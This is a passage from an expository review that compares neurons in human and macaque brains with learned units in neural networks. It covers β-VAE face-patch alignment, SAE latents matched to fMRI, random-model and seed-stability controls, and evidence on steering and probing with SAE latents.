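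Sampling differences may also explain why context seems to matter so much more during podcasts than in the experiments where the story or question didn't affect concept cells' responses. Those experiments tested neurons chosen for a clear response to one person or thing. The podcast study included every well-isolated neuron, and most of those were probably never concept cells. None of the studies recorded the same neurons with both pictures and running speech, so we can't determine from them whether a concept cell becomes polysemantic during speech.

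### An experiment that would decide

To find out, researchers could record the same neurons under both conditions. They would first show the patient about 100 pictures to look for concept cells. They would then fit the podcast model to an ordinary story and use it to predict several unrelated words that should drive each neuron, including words the patient hasn't yet heard in the experiment.

One narrator would then read new stories containing those words, the names of the concept cells' preferred people and things, and some control words. If 40 test words each occurred 20 times, at least two seconds apart, this would take about 27 minutes. The gap would keep the responses separate, and the repetitions would let researchers measure each response directly instead of estimating it from embeddings. Researchers should include each test word in at least two stories and also play it by itself.

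If Yan and Hayden are right about the continuum, a neuron that responded to only one person's pictures should respond reliably to several unrelated words in the stories, including words the model predicted in advance. If concept cells represent the same person in words as in pictures, the neuron should respond to that person's name in every story and to little else except close associates. The unrelated preferences might also appear only in neurons that were never selective for pictures, which would mean the hippocampus contains both kinds of cell. If no neurons responded to the predicted words once neighbouring words were two seconds away, the scattered preferences in the podcast study probably came from the method.

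## Learned features compared with recorded neurons

A network trained on photographs receives no information about neurons. If its units respond to pictures much as recorded neurons do, the network and the brain may represent the same variables in the world. Researchers have tested this most closely in the macaque's face patches, small areas near the end of the visual pathway where many neurons respond more to faces than to other objects.

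### Face cells follow axes

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, found that a face cell's firing rate depends on where a face falls along one axis of a "face space". This space has 50 dimensions, according to The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*. Some describe shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and others describe appearance, the texture that remains after removing differences in shape. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes the rule as

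$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c_0$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ lists the face's features, $\mathbf{c}$ gives the cell's weight on each, and $c_0$ is a constant.

Suppose a cell's firing rate is 20 spikes per second, plus 3 times a face's score for eye spacing and 4 times its score for skin brightness. A face that scores 4 for spacing and 0 for brightness makes the cell fire at 32 spikes per second, and so does a face that scores 0 for spacing and 3 for brightness. Chang and Tsao confirmed this kind of prediction by constructing faces that looked very different but made a cell fire at the same rate.

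So these cells do not each stand for one person, as a concept cell seems to. In a commentary, Rossion and Taubert (2017) object that nobody had seriously believed they did, since researchers had long proposed a population code for faces. But the axis code leaves open whether a cell's axis is meaningful. In Chang and Tsao's face space, explaining one neuron took about six dimensions on average. Its axis could be an arbitrary mixture of those dimensions, or a meaningful variable that this particular space splits across them.

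### The β-VAE

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, looked for better axes with a network called a β-VAE. Like an SAE, it rebuilds its input from latents. But its encoder gives each latent a range of likely values instead of one number, and the decoder has to work from a random value in that range. Training maximises

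$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the latents $z$ allow an accurate reconstruction of the image $x$. The second is a penalty that measures how far the encoder's ranges, $q(z|x)$, depart from a standard bell curve, $p(z)$, that is the same for every image. A latent that always returns this bell curve adds nothing to the penalty but carries no information. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\beta=1$ gives an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE). With a larger $\beta$, fewer latents stay informative, and those that do tend to control separate properties, such as age or hairstyle, which researchers call disentanglement.

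A β-VAE limits how many latents carry information across all inputs, whereas an SAE limits how many are active for each input. A β-VAE's success would therefore support the idea that learned units can match neurons, but it would not be evidence for sparsity in particular.

The neural data came from 159 neurons in AM, one of the face patches, recorded while two macaques viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. The β-VAE was trained on mirror images of 2,100 faces, nearly all of which the monkeys had also seen. In one test, 300 people chose labels for the changes that 11 latents produced in a face. On average, 32% chose the most popular label, compared with 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 71% for the clearest latent to 11% for the least clear, so some of the latents called meaningful have no obvious meaning.

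### Scoring a one-to-one match

To measure how well single latents match single neurons, Higgins and colleagues predicted each neuron's response from a weighted sum of latents, using a method that sets unneeded weights to zero. If $p_d$ is latent $d$'s share of a neuron's total weight and there are $D$ latents, the neuron's score is

$$1+\sum_{d} p_d\log_D p_d$$

With 50 latents, the score is 1 for a neuron that depends on one latent, 0.82 for a neuron that depends equally on two, and 0 for a neuron that depends equally on all 50. The model's alignment score is the average of these scores over neurons, with more weight on neurons with larger regression weights.

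The β-VAE scored higher than every alternative: principal and independent components, an ordinary autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, two networks trained to recognise faces, and the hand-built face model behind Chang and Tsao's axes. It also scored as high as small random subsets of the real neurons did against the full population.

The researchers also paired each latent with one neuron and used those neurons to reconstruct 62 faces that the monkeys had seen but the models had not. The β-VAE needed 12 neurons, compared with 27 for the VAE and 30 for the autoencoder. People judged the β-VAE's reconstructions better than the autoencoder's and about as good as the VAE's.

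A high alignment score doesn't mean that the latents explain most of what the neurons do. A neuron that no latent predicts leaves the score unchanged, and one latent can predict many neurons. A single β-VAE latent explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the hand-built model for only about 10% of neurons. Higgins and colleagues accept that their latents cover only some of the ways faces differ.

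Having few informative latents also raises a model's score. If only 11 of 50 latents carry information, a neuron that depends equally on all 11 still scores 0.39. The researchers therefore included random units matched to the β-VAE for sparseness, and these scored much lower.

Another control replaced the neurons with artificial ones, each a random weighted average of all 159. The β-VAE's alignment fell almost to the level of the random units, which suggests that the individual neurons matter and not just the information they jointly carry. This is a good control, but a pure rotation would be a cleaner test. Because all the weights were positive, any two artificial neurons would correlate at about 0.64 even if the real ones were independent, and a rotation would avoid this added similarity.

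Higgins and colleagues trained 400 β-VAEs, with 40 values of $\beta$ and ten random starts for each. They scored each model's disentanglement by how well its latents matched those of other models with the same $\beta$ but different starts. This score uses no neural data, yet it correlated with alignment at 0.96, so the models whose latents reappeared most reliably also matched the neurons best. Raising $\beta$ could have improved both scores separately, but they report that the relationship also held among models with the same $\beta$.

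*Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* made a similar comparison with motion-sensitive neurons in area MT. Hierarchical and ordinary models predicted the neurons' responses about equally well, but the hierarchical VAEs' latents aligned better with single neurons. A model can therefore contain the information needed to predict neurons' responses without dividing it among its units as the brain does.

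### One cell, two axes

A face cell may not have one fixed axis for a learned feature to match. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and calculated each cell's axis in 20-millisecond steps. At first, cells used similar axes for faces and objects, which would help detect that a face was present. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the axes for faces changed. In the patch called ML, 62% of cells reversed their tuning along the two main dimensions of the space. Activity became sparser, and the cells began to signal finer details that distinguish faces. In another patch, AM, 57% of cells reversed their tuning somewhat later.

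An average firing rate combines both phases, so a latent that matches the average might match neither the early code nor the late one. The β-VAE comparison should therefore be repeated for each phase.

There is also evidence that the later face patches represent smaller parts than a label such as "age" suggests. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between pictures of macaques and found that neurons in AM responded mainly to individual features and very little to combinations.

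### Disentangled models and human brain scans

Recording from single neurons in people requires surgery, so most human comparisons use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel typically contains at least tens of thousands of neurons.

In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) used brain scans of four people who had each viewed about 8,000 faces. Their model was a FactorVAE, a relative of the β-VAE, with 24 latents. The researchers themselves inspected the latents and agreed on labels for 16. The other eight seemed to mix several properties.

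A weighted sum of the latents did better than chance at predicting how two face-selective brain regions responded to 20 new faces. Lighting and overall image tone best predicted responses in the region nearer the back of the brain, while smiles and skin tone were among the predictors for the region further forward. When brain activity was used to tell the faces apart, the eight latents related to identity worked nearly as well as all 24.

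However, the model's labels had large gaps. Five of the 16 were about hair and several others about lighting, background or viewpoint, but none described the shape of the eyes or nose. The model therefore either lacked the details that seem to drive many macaque face cells or represented them in its unlabelled latents. Soulos and Isik acknowledge that their small model was less expressive than larger ones. An earlier VAE with 1,024 latents had decoded the same scans much more accurately.

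Disentanglement also made little difference to the predictions. An ordinary VAE, whose latents each mixed several properties, did about as well. We should expect this when researchers fit each voxel with a weighted sum of latents, because the weights can undo the mixing. The scans can show that a region carries information about smiles without showing that any neuron represents smiles separately.

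### Matching SAE latents to brain regions

*SAEs-BrainMap*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses activity in human visual cortex to pick out latents of vision models that represent general concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in detail a method with almost the same name as SAEs-BrainMap. They trained an SAE on every layer of six vision models and compared the latents with brain scans of eight people viewing thousands of everyday photographs. They then chose the most similar latent for each voxel.

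The latents chosen as closest to face, body, scene, word and food regions responded to pictures of those things, and earlier model layers tended to match earlier visual areas. But similarity averaged only 0.24, and the highest value, 0.76, was exceptional. At the average level, a latent accounts for about 6% of a voxel's variation. Noise in the scans explains part of the shortfall, since even models trained specifically to predict the voxels averaged only 0.34.

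Choosing the best latent from so many inflates the match, but not by enough to explain it. One model has 12 layers with 12,288 latents each, and the best of that many unrelated random signals would reach a similarity of only about 0.05 across 9,000 pictures. It is less clear whether sparsity helped. Mao and colleagues compared the latents' values before ReLU, which are not sparse, and in their main analysis they didn't test whether random directions in the same models would match equally well.

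Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, explain why SAEs might help. If two networks represent the same features but mix them differently across their neurons, their individual neurons will match poorly. For example, a neuron that mixes three independent features equally can have a correlation of at most $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58, with a neuron that represents only one of them. Recovering the features in both networks would allow them to be matched one to one.

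In small artificial networks with 64 known features and 16 or 32 neurons, replacing neurons with SAE latents improved the match between networks, with randomly initialised SAEs as a control. The match also improved between vision models trained from different random starts, except at a middle layer of ResNet50, where it got worse. Latents improved linear predictions of human brain responses by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. Longon and colleagues caution that the SAEs might have constructed useful new representations instead of undoing superposition.

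Other comparisons are less favourable to SAEs. In *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), SAE latents predicted brain scans less well than a method based on visual prototypes, and the latents most important for a given region formed a less coherent group. For language, *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.285 between predicted and measured brain activity with about 16,000 SAE latents, and 0.251 with principal components. Answers to about 100 plain questions about the text reached 0.278, not significantly different from the SAE result, so quite different sets of features can evidently predict the same brain activity about equally well.

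### Sparse dictionaries fitted to brain activity

Researchers can also train an SAE on brain recordings. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) did this with the fMRI responses in each visual region, so that each latent stood for a pattern across voxels. It then used language and vision models to check whether the pictures that most strongly activated a pattern shared any of about 1,300 concepts. The table gives the number of concepts for which at least one pattern scored above 0.5, averaged across people.

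| Method | Measured scans only | With predicted scans added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| Principal components | 20 | 78 |
| Independent components | 11 | 207 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 |

With real scans alone, the SAE found far more concepts than the other methods, including patterns for open mouths and bent knees. But the count favours methods that produce many patterns, because one matching pattern is enough for each concept. The scores also depend on the strongest responses, so a pattern can score well even if it misses most pictures of its concept.

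The predicted scans came from an artificial network that estimates a person's response to a new photograph. Adding about 120,000 of them nearly eliminated the SAE's advantage over independent components. Wasserman and colleagues checked their interpretations against measured scans. This check is essential because some of the structure in the predicted scans may come from the network that produced them.

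In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) applied an SAE to a model trained on neural recordings rather than to the recordings themselves. The model, POYO+, is a transformer trained to decode what 256 mice saw and did from recordings of their visual cortex. The best version of the SAE kept 20 of its 192 latents active. Passing the model's activity through the SAE lowered the model's accuracy at identifying the direction of moving stripes from about 45% to just over 40%, where guessing would give 12.5%.

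The typical latent responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and flicker rate, compared with 90% for the model's original units. Some of this selectivity follows from allowing only 20 latents to be active. The researchers mapped each latent against the model's own estimates of the stimulus, so a latent could be perfectly tuned to a wrong estimate. These latents describe how a decoder organises neural data, and the neurons themselves may not be organised the same way.

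### What can produce a match

A brain region's responses can correlate strongly with a latent's without representing the same thing. Suppose a region responds equally to all faces, which appear in 20% of pictures, and a latent responds only to smiling faces, which appear in 10%. Their responses correlate at 0.67, although the region doesn't distinguish smiling faces from unsmiling ones. A latent for unsmiling faces would have the same correlation with the region, even though the two latents are never active together.

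Flexible matching is even less informative. If two latents each mix the same two independent neurons equally, weighted sums of the latents can reproduce each neuron perfectly, but the best correlation between any one latent and one neuron is only 0.71. Single-neuron matches are therefore stronger evidence, because they can distinguish a model with the same units from one that only has the same information.

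| Study | Compared with | Test on new stimuli | Control for mixing | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | Single neurons | 62 faces | Blended neurons | Random sparse units |
| Soulos and Isik | Voxels | 20 faces | Ordinary VAE | Permutation test |
| Mao and colleagues | Voxels | None | None | None |
| Longon and colleagues | Voxels | Held-out pictures | None | Random SAEs, between models |

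Adding an untrained model to all of these would be valuable, because random networks can also respond to contrast, colour and position. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that readable latents don't guarantee a model has learned anything.

Even a one-to-one match between trained units and neurons could come from a shared bias. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, ask whether the axes of individual neurons are special or arbitrary. They could be special for reasons that have little to do with the world's categories. Nonnegative firing can fix a code's axes, as the low-energy theories predict, and *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests whether nonlinear units do the same in artificial networks. *Representation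 Biases* reports that models also represent some features more strongly because those features are simpler or more common in the data. If brains have similar tendencies, models and brains could share a convenient description that leaves out variables that matter.

The photographs can also make a latent and a neuron agree. People labelling the β-VAE's latents sometimes divided their votes between gender and hair length. If most women in the photographs had long hair, a latent that tracked hair length could match a neuron that tracked jaw shape. Pictures of long-haired men and short-haired women would separate the two. Mirror-reversing the faces would not, and neither would the 62 held-out faces, because the researchers drew them at random from the same collection.

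## Controls and interventions

As with photographs, meaningful patterns in text can make a language model's latents look meaningful, whatever the model does with those patterns. To find out what the model contributes, researchers can undo its training and check whether readable latents still appear.

### SAEs on untrained models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, the researchers replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings of the input tokens and randomised the rest. A third version was the model before its first training step. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

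Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as its layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. The researchers picked 100 latents at random from each SAE. They scored the latents' explanations much as O'Neill and colleagues did, by asking a language model whether the tokens highlighted in an example were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

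For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to 0.5. Randomised versions of the smallest model scored lower, so the overlap seems to increase with model size. The trained and randomised versions also had similar reconstruction quality in many settings.

Latents from randomised models mostly responded to a single word or fragment. One responded to "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents. The number of different tokens that activated each latent increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised models. Only trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to explain.

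One possible reason is that random weights preserve sparse structure. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, $Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which changes the directions but keeps the same few coefficients, $z$. An SAE can therefore still recover which word was present.

The latent for "papers" tracks a real variable, the word itself. But training the language model did not produce this latent, so a high score for such a latent is not evidence that the model has learned anything. The researchers stress that SAEs on trained models may still capture learned features. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

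### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B with either the encoder rows or the decoder columns fixed at random values. In a looser version, each decoder column could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

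In one causal editing test, the experimenter copies the values of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

| SAE version | Share of variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
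| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The looser version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on the usual measures don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features, though they don't reject SAEs as such.

The looser version is less random than it sounds, however, because a column with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that direction ($0.8^2+0.6^2=1$). Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a column could learn a lot within this limit. The versions with a fixed half did clearly worse on both measures in the table. The most worrying result is that about 30% of the latents in the fixed-encoder version still had interpretability scores above 0.7, even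 though random weights largely determined what they responded to.

The researchers also tested normal SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. When all features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three but still explained 67% of the variance. When the features varied widely in frequency, as they probably do in language, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

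### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the same latents reappear when only the random seed changes. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, then paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7.

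Only 42% of latents met this standard in SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% did. About 35% of latents across nine SAEs for the Pythia model appeared in only one of the SAEs.

The overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more than top-k SAEs, even at the same sparsity. These effects help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, found that over 90% of latents recurred. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAEs to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can settle.

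Some of the latents that didn't recur were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. The latent it was paired with in the second SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss features that a person would easily recognise.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. But most latents recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none, so the average is misleading. It is also hard to compare with the 42% figure, because the researchers used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and matched latents by their decoder columns alone.

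The researchers removed groups of stable or unstable latents from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result to GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable latents, because these were active less than half as often, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage to the model's predictions. Explanations of unstable latents were more likely to mention word fragments (39%, against 11% for stable latents).

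Unstable latents are not simply noise, because the region of activation space that they jointly span was similar in each SAE. Suppose one SAE has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space. Another SAE could instead learn these perpendicular directions:

$$\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac23\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right)$$

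The two sets span the same space, but each latent's best match has a similarity of 0.67, just below the threshold, so all three would count as missing. The SAEs capture the same part of the activation but divide it differently, much as different SAEs tiled the same circle in different places.

### Making consistency a goal

Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report how well features agree between training runs. They propose matching the features of two dictionaries and averaging the similarity of the matched directions, and they report a score of 0.80 for top-k SAEs on a language model. This score doesn't measure the share of latents that recur. Nelson and colleagues found nearly the same agreement, 0.81, between SAEs that shared only 40% of their active latents.

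As a more direct remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its latents became less repeatable during training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

Stability is also easy to overstate. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that keeping an SAE's encoder and decoder aligned makes training runs agree more. It also reports that another method, the archetypal SAE, appeared stable because its runs shared a starting point. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similar latents in neighbouring layers may partly reflect the seed.

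A feature can be useful without being repeatable. The fly's Kenyon cells are wired randomly, so their responses differ from one fly to the next, but each fly still uses them. There is less reason to value a latent that depends on the training seed, because the model may not use it.

### Separating real associations from chance

Even a stable latent can appear to track a variable by chance. If none of 32,768 latents were related to sentiment, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would still flag about 328 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls for this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. Each copy has the same correlations with the other latents as its original, but no information of its own about sentiment.

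A classifier then predicts sentiment from the originals and copies together. If $\beta_j$ is its weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy, the latent's score is

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

An irrelevant latent is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method picks the lowest threshold $t$ for which

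$$\frac{1+\text{number of scores at or below }-t}{\text{number of scores at or above }t}\le 0.1$$

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and 129 passed. That many could pass only if no more than 11 latents had an equally strong negative score.

Enkhbayar overstates the result by describing the other 75% of latents as noise or spurious correlations. A latent that perfectly detected French text would also fail this test, because it has nothing to do with sentiment. The guarantee also requires realistic copies, but Enkhbayar drew them from bell curves, whereas SAE latents are usually zero and never negative. Passing the test shows that a latent carries information about sentiment, but not that the model uses that information.

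### Does a latent respond whenever it should?

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for gaps like those that absorption leaves in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 examples that activated the latent and asked for ten similar texts. They measured the latent's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it.

The study tested 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. Most responded well to the new texts, but of the 1,347 that were easiest to interpret, 82 responded to half or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. The failures don't seem to be due to poor imitation. People who compared the failed texts with the originals judged 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated the latent.

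Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. It may well be even lower than reported, because the researchers excluded 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs. Those latents either activated too rarely to provide 15 examples or did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

The test also misses gaps that follow a pattern. If a latent for French responds only to recipes, all 15 examples will be French recipes, and so will the imitations. The latent would score perfectly even though it misses every French legal document. To catch such a gap, researchers need to define the concept independently of the latent, as the study of absorption did by using the first letters of words.

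### Driving neurons in mice and monkeys

Showing that a system uses a unit requires an intervention, so none of these tests can show it. In 2019 Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues trained mice to lick when they saw stripes at one angle and not when they saw stripes at another. They made neurons in V1 sensitive to light and used a laser to activate individual cells. Activating just two neurons from the group that normally responded to the "lick" stripes improved the mice's performance, and could make them lick even with no stripes on the screen. Activating unselective neurons during the task made performance worse.

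The two neurons had this effect because they activated the rest of their group. The experiment is strong evidence that the mouse uses the group's activity, but it doesn't show that two neurons represent the stripes by themselves.

In 2006 Seyed-Reza Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky tested face-selective neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys judged whether noisy pictures showed a face. A small electric current at face-selective sites made them choose "face" more often, while the same current at other sites in the area did not. The bias was larger at sites where the neurons were more selective for faces.

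An electric current activates a whole cluster of cells, so this experiment can't isolate single neurons either. It is convincing because the recordings predicted the effect of the current.

### What an intervention on a latent changes

Researchers usually steer a language model by setting one latent to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rebuilding the activation. They also add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so everything else cancels and the new activation is

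$$h' = h+(\alpha-z_f)\,d_f$$

Here $z_f$ is the latent's original value and $d_f$ is its decoder column. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the latent (ablation). Whatever the value of $\alpha$, the intervention only moves the activation along one direction. Researchers could run the same experiment if they had chosen that direction by another method, so a success supports the direction but not the SAE's division of the activation into latents.

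An SAE detects a feature with an encoder row, but an experimenter steers with the matching decoder column, and the two can point in different directions. A latent could detect French very well even if pushing along its decoder column did something else. A neuron is simpler because the spikes an experimenter records are also the signal other cells receive.

Pushing along one direction can also affect other features. In the earlier toy model with two neurons, French has the direction $(1,0)$ and cooking has $(-0.6,0.8)$. Suppose a text is about cooking at strength 1 and we add French at strength 1. The activation becomes $(0.4,0.8)$. A later layer that measures the cooking direction now gets 0.4 instead of 1, although we never changed the cooking latent. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be more French, less cooking, or both.

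Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how much two latents normally interact in an SAE's reconstructions:

$$I_{ij}=(d_i\cdot d_j)\,\langle z_iz_j\rangle$$

The interaction between two latents depends on how much their directions overlap and on the average product of their activations. Latents with overlapping directions don't interact if they are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams found that some SAE designs reduce the overlap specifically between latents that are often active together. Steering can still make overlapping latents interact, because an experimenter may activate a latent in a text where it would never normally be active, alongside latents whose directions overlap with it.

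Stimulating a neuron also has side effects, as the mouse experiments show, but those effects travel through the brain's own connections. When an analyst pushes on a latent, the choice of dictionary partly determines the direction of the push. Pushing equally hard along other directions, including some from an SAE trained with another seed, would be a better control than not intervening.

### How well steering works

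*AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning also beat steering with SAE latents.

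Part of the problem was the choice of latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each latent two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate the latent match the words its direction promotes. The output score measures how well those words match the latent's actual effect on the text the model generates. Latents with high output scores steered well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. In the face-selective sites in monkeys, by contrast, what activated the neurons predicted what stimulating them would do.

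In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs. They labelled latents using the topic tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, kept the 50 best matches between latent and tag, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. Steering then came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but still did worse than prompting. Surprisingly, steering worked nearly as well without the output score, so latents that closely matched a human label often had the expected effect.

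This is good evidence that some latents have accurate labels. It is weaker evidence about a typical latent, because the researchers kept only the best matches and the simpler labels also improved the results for prompting. The researchers describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

Other work also finds that results depend heavily on which latents researchers choose. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), including latents whose directions resemble a probe's works better than picking only those that correlate best with a behaviour. This makes sense if feature splitting has spread a concept over several latents. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) excluded latents with almost no effect on a nine-billion-parameter model and tried to steer with the rest. Only 2.7% of those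 at layer 20 failed to steer the model at any strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. A latent may therefore fail to steer because of the layer or the strength, even if its label is correct.

Results for removing or suppressing features are also mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which ablating latents was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming) when labelled data was scarce. It cites another in which holding latents at fixed values worked less well than simpler methods for making a model forget knowledge about biological weapons.

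### Detecting concepts and discovering them

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE latents help detect known concepts. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page, and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods. They then repeated the selection with classifiers that used SAE latents among the options, and checked whether performance on new examples improved.

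With plenty of data, the SAE classifier was chosen for 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. It also didn't improve average performance when there were few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. SAE classifiers often did worse than ordinary ones when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

An ordinary probe has access to the whole activation, while an SAE discards part of it, so latents could match real concepts and still lose to a probe. The result with few examples is harder to explain this way. If a concept had its own latent, a handful of examples should be enough to find it, while an ordinary probe would have to work out a direction among thousands of dimensions. Latents should therefore have had their greatest advantage when examples were few, but on average they had none.

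These results and those of *AxBench* led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues respond that both evaluations start from a known concept, whereas SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, a researcher studying why people click on news headlines can train an SAE on headlines to get candidate concepts, such as protests or economic inequality, and then check which ones predict clicks. Researchers have also used related methods to study which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

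The argument is convincing because a latent used for discovery only has to give researchers an idea, which they can then test on new data without the SAE. It doesn't matter much if the latent misses some cases or would disappear with another seed. But the seed does affect which concepts a search misses. About a third of latents appeared in only one of nine SAEs, so failing to find a latent for some concept in one SAE is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.
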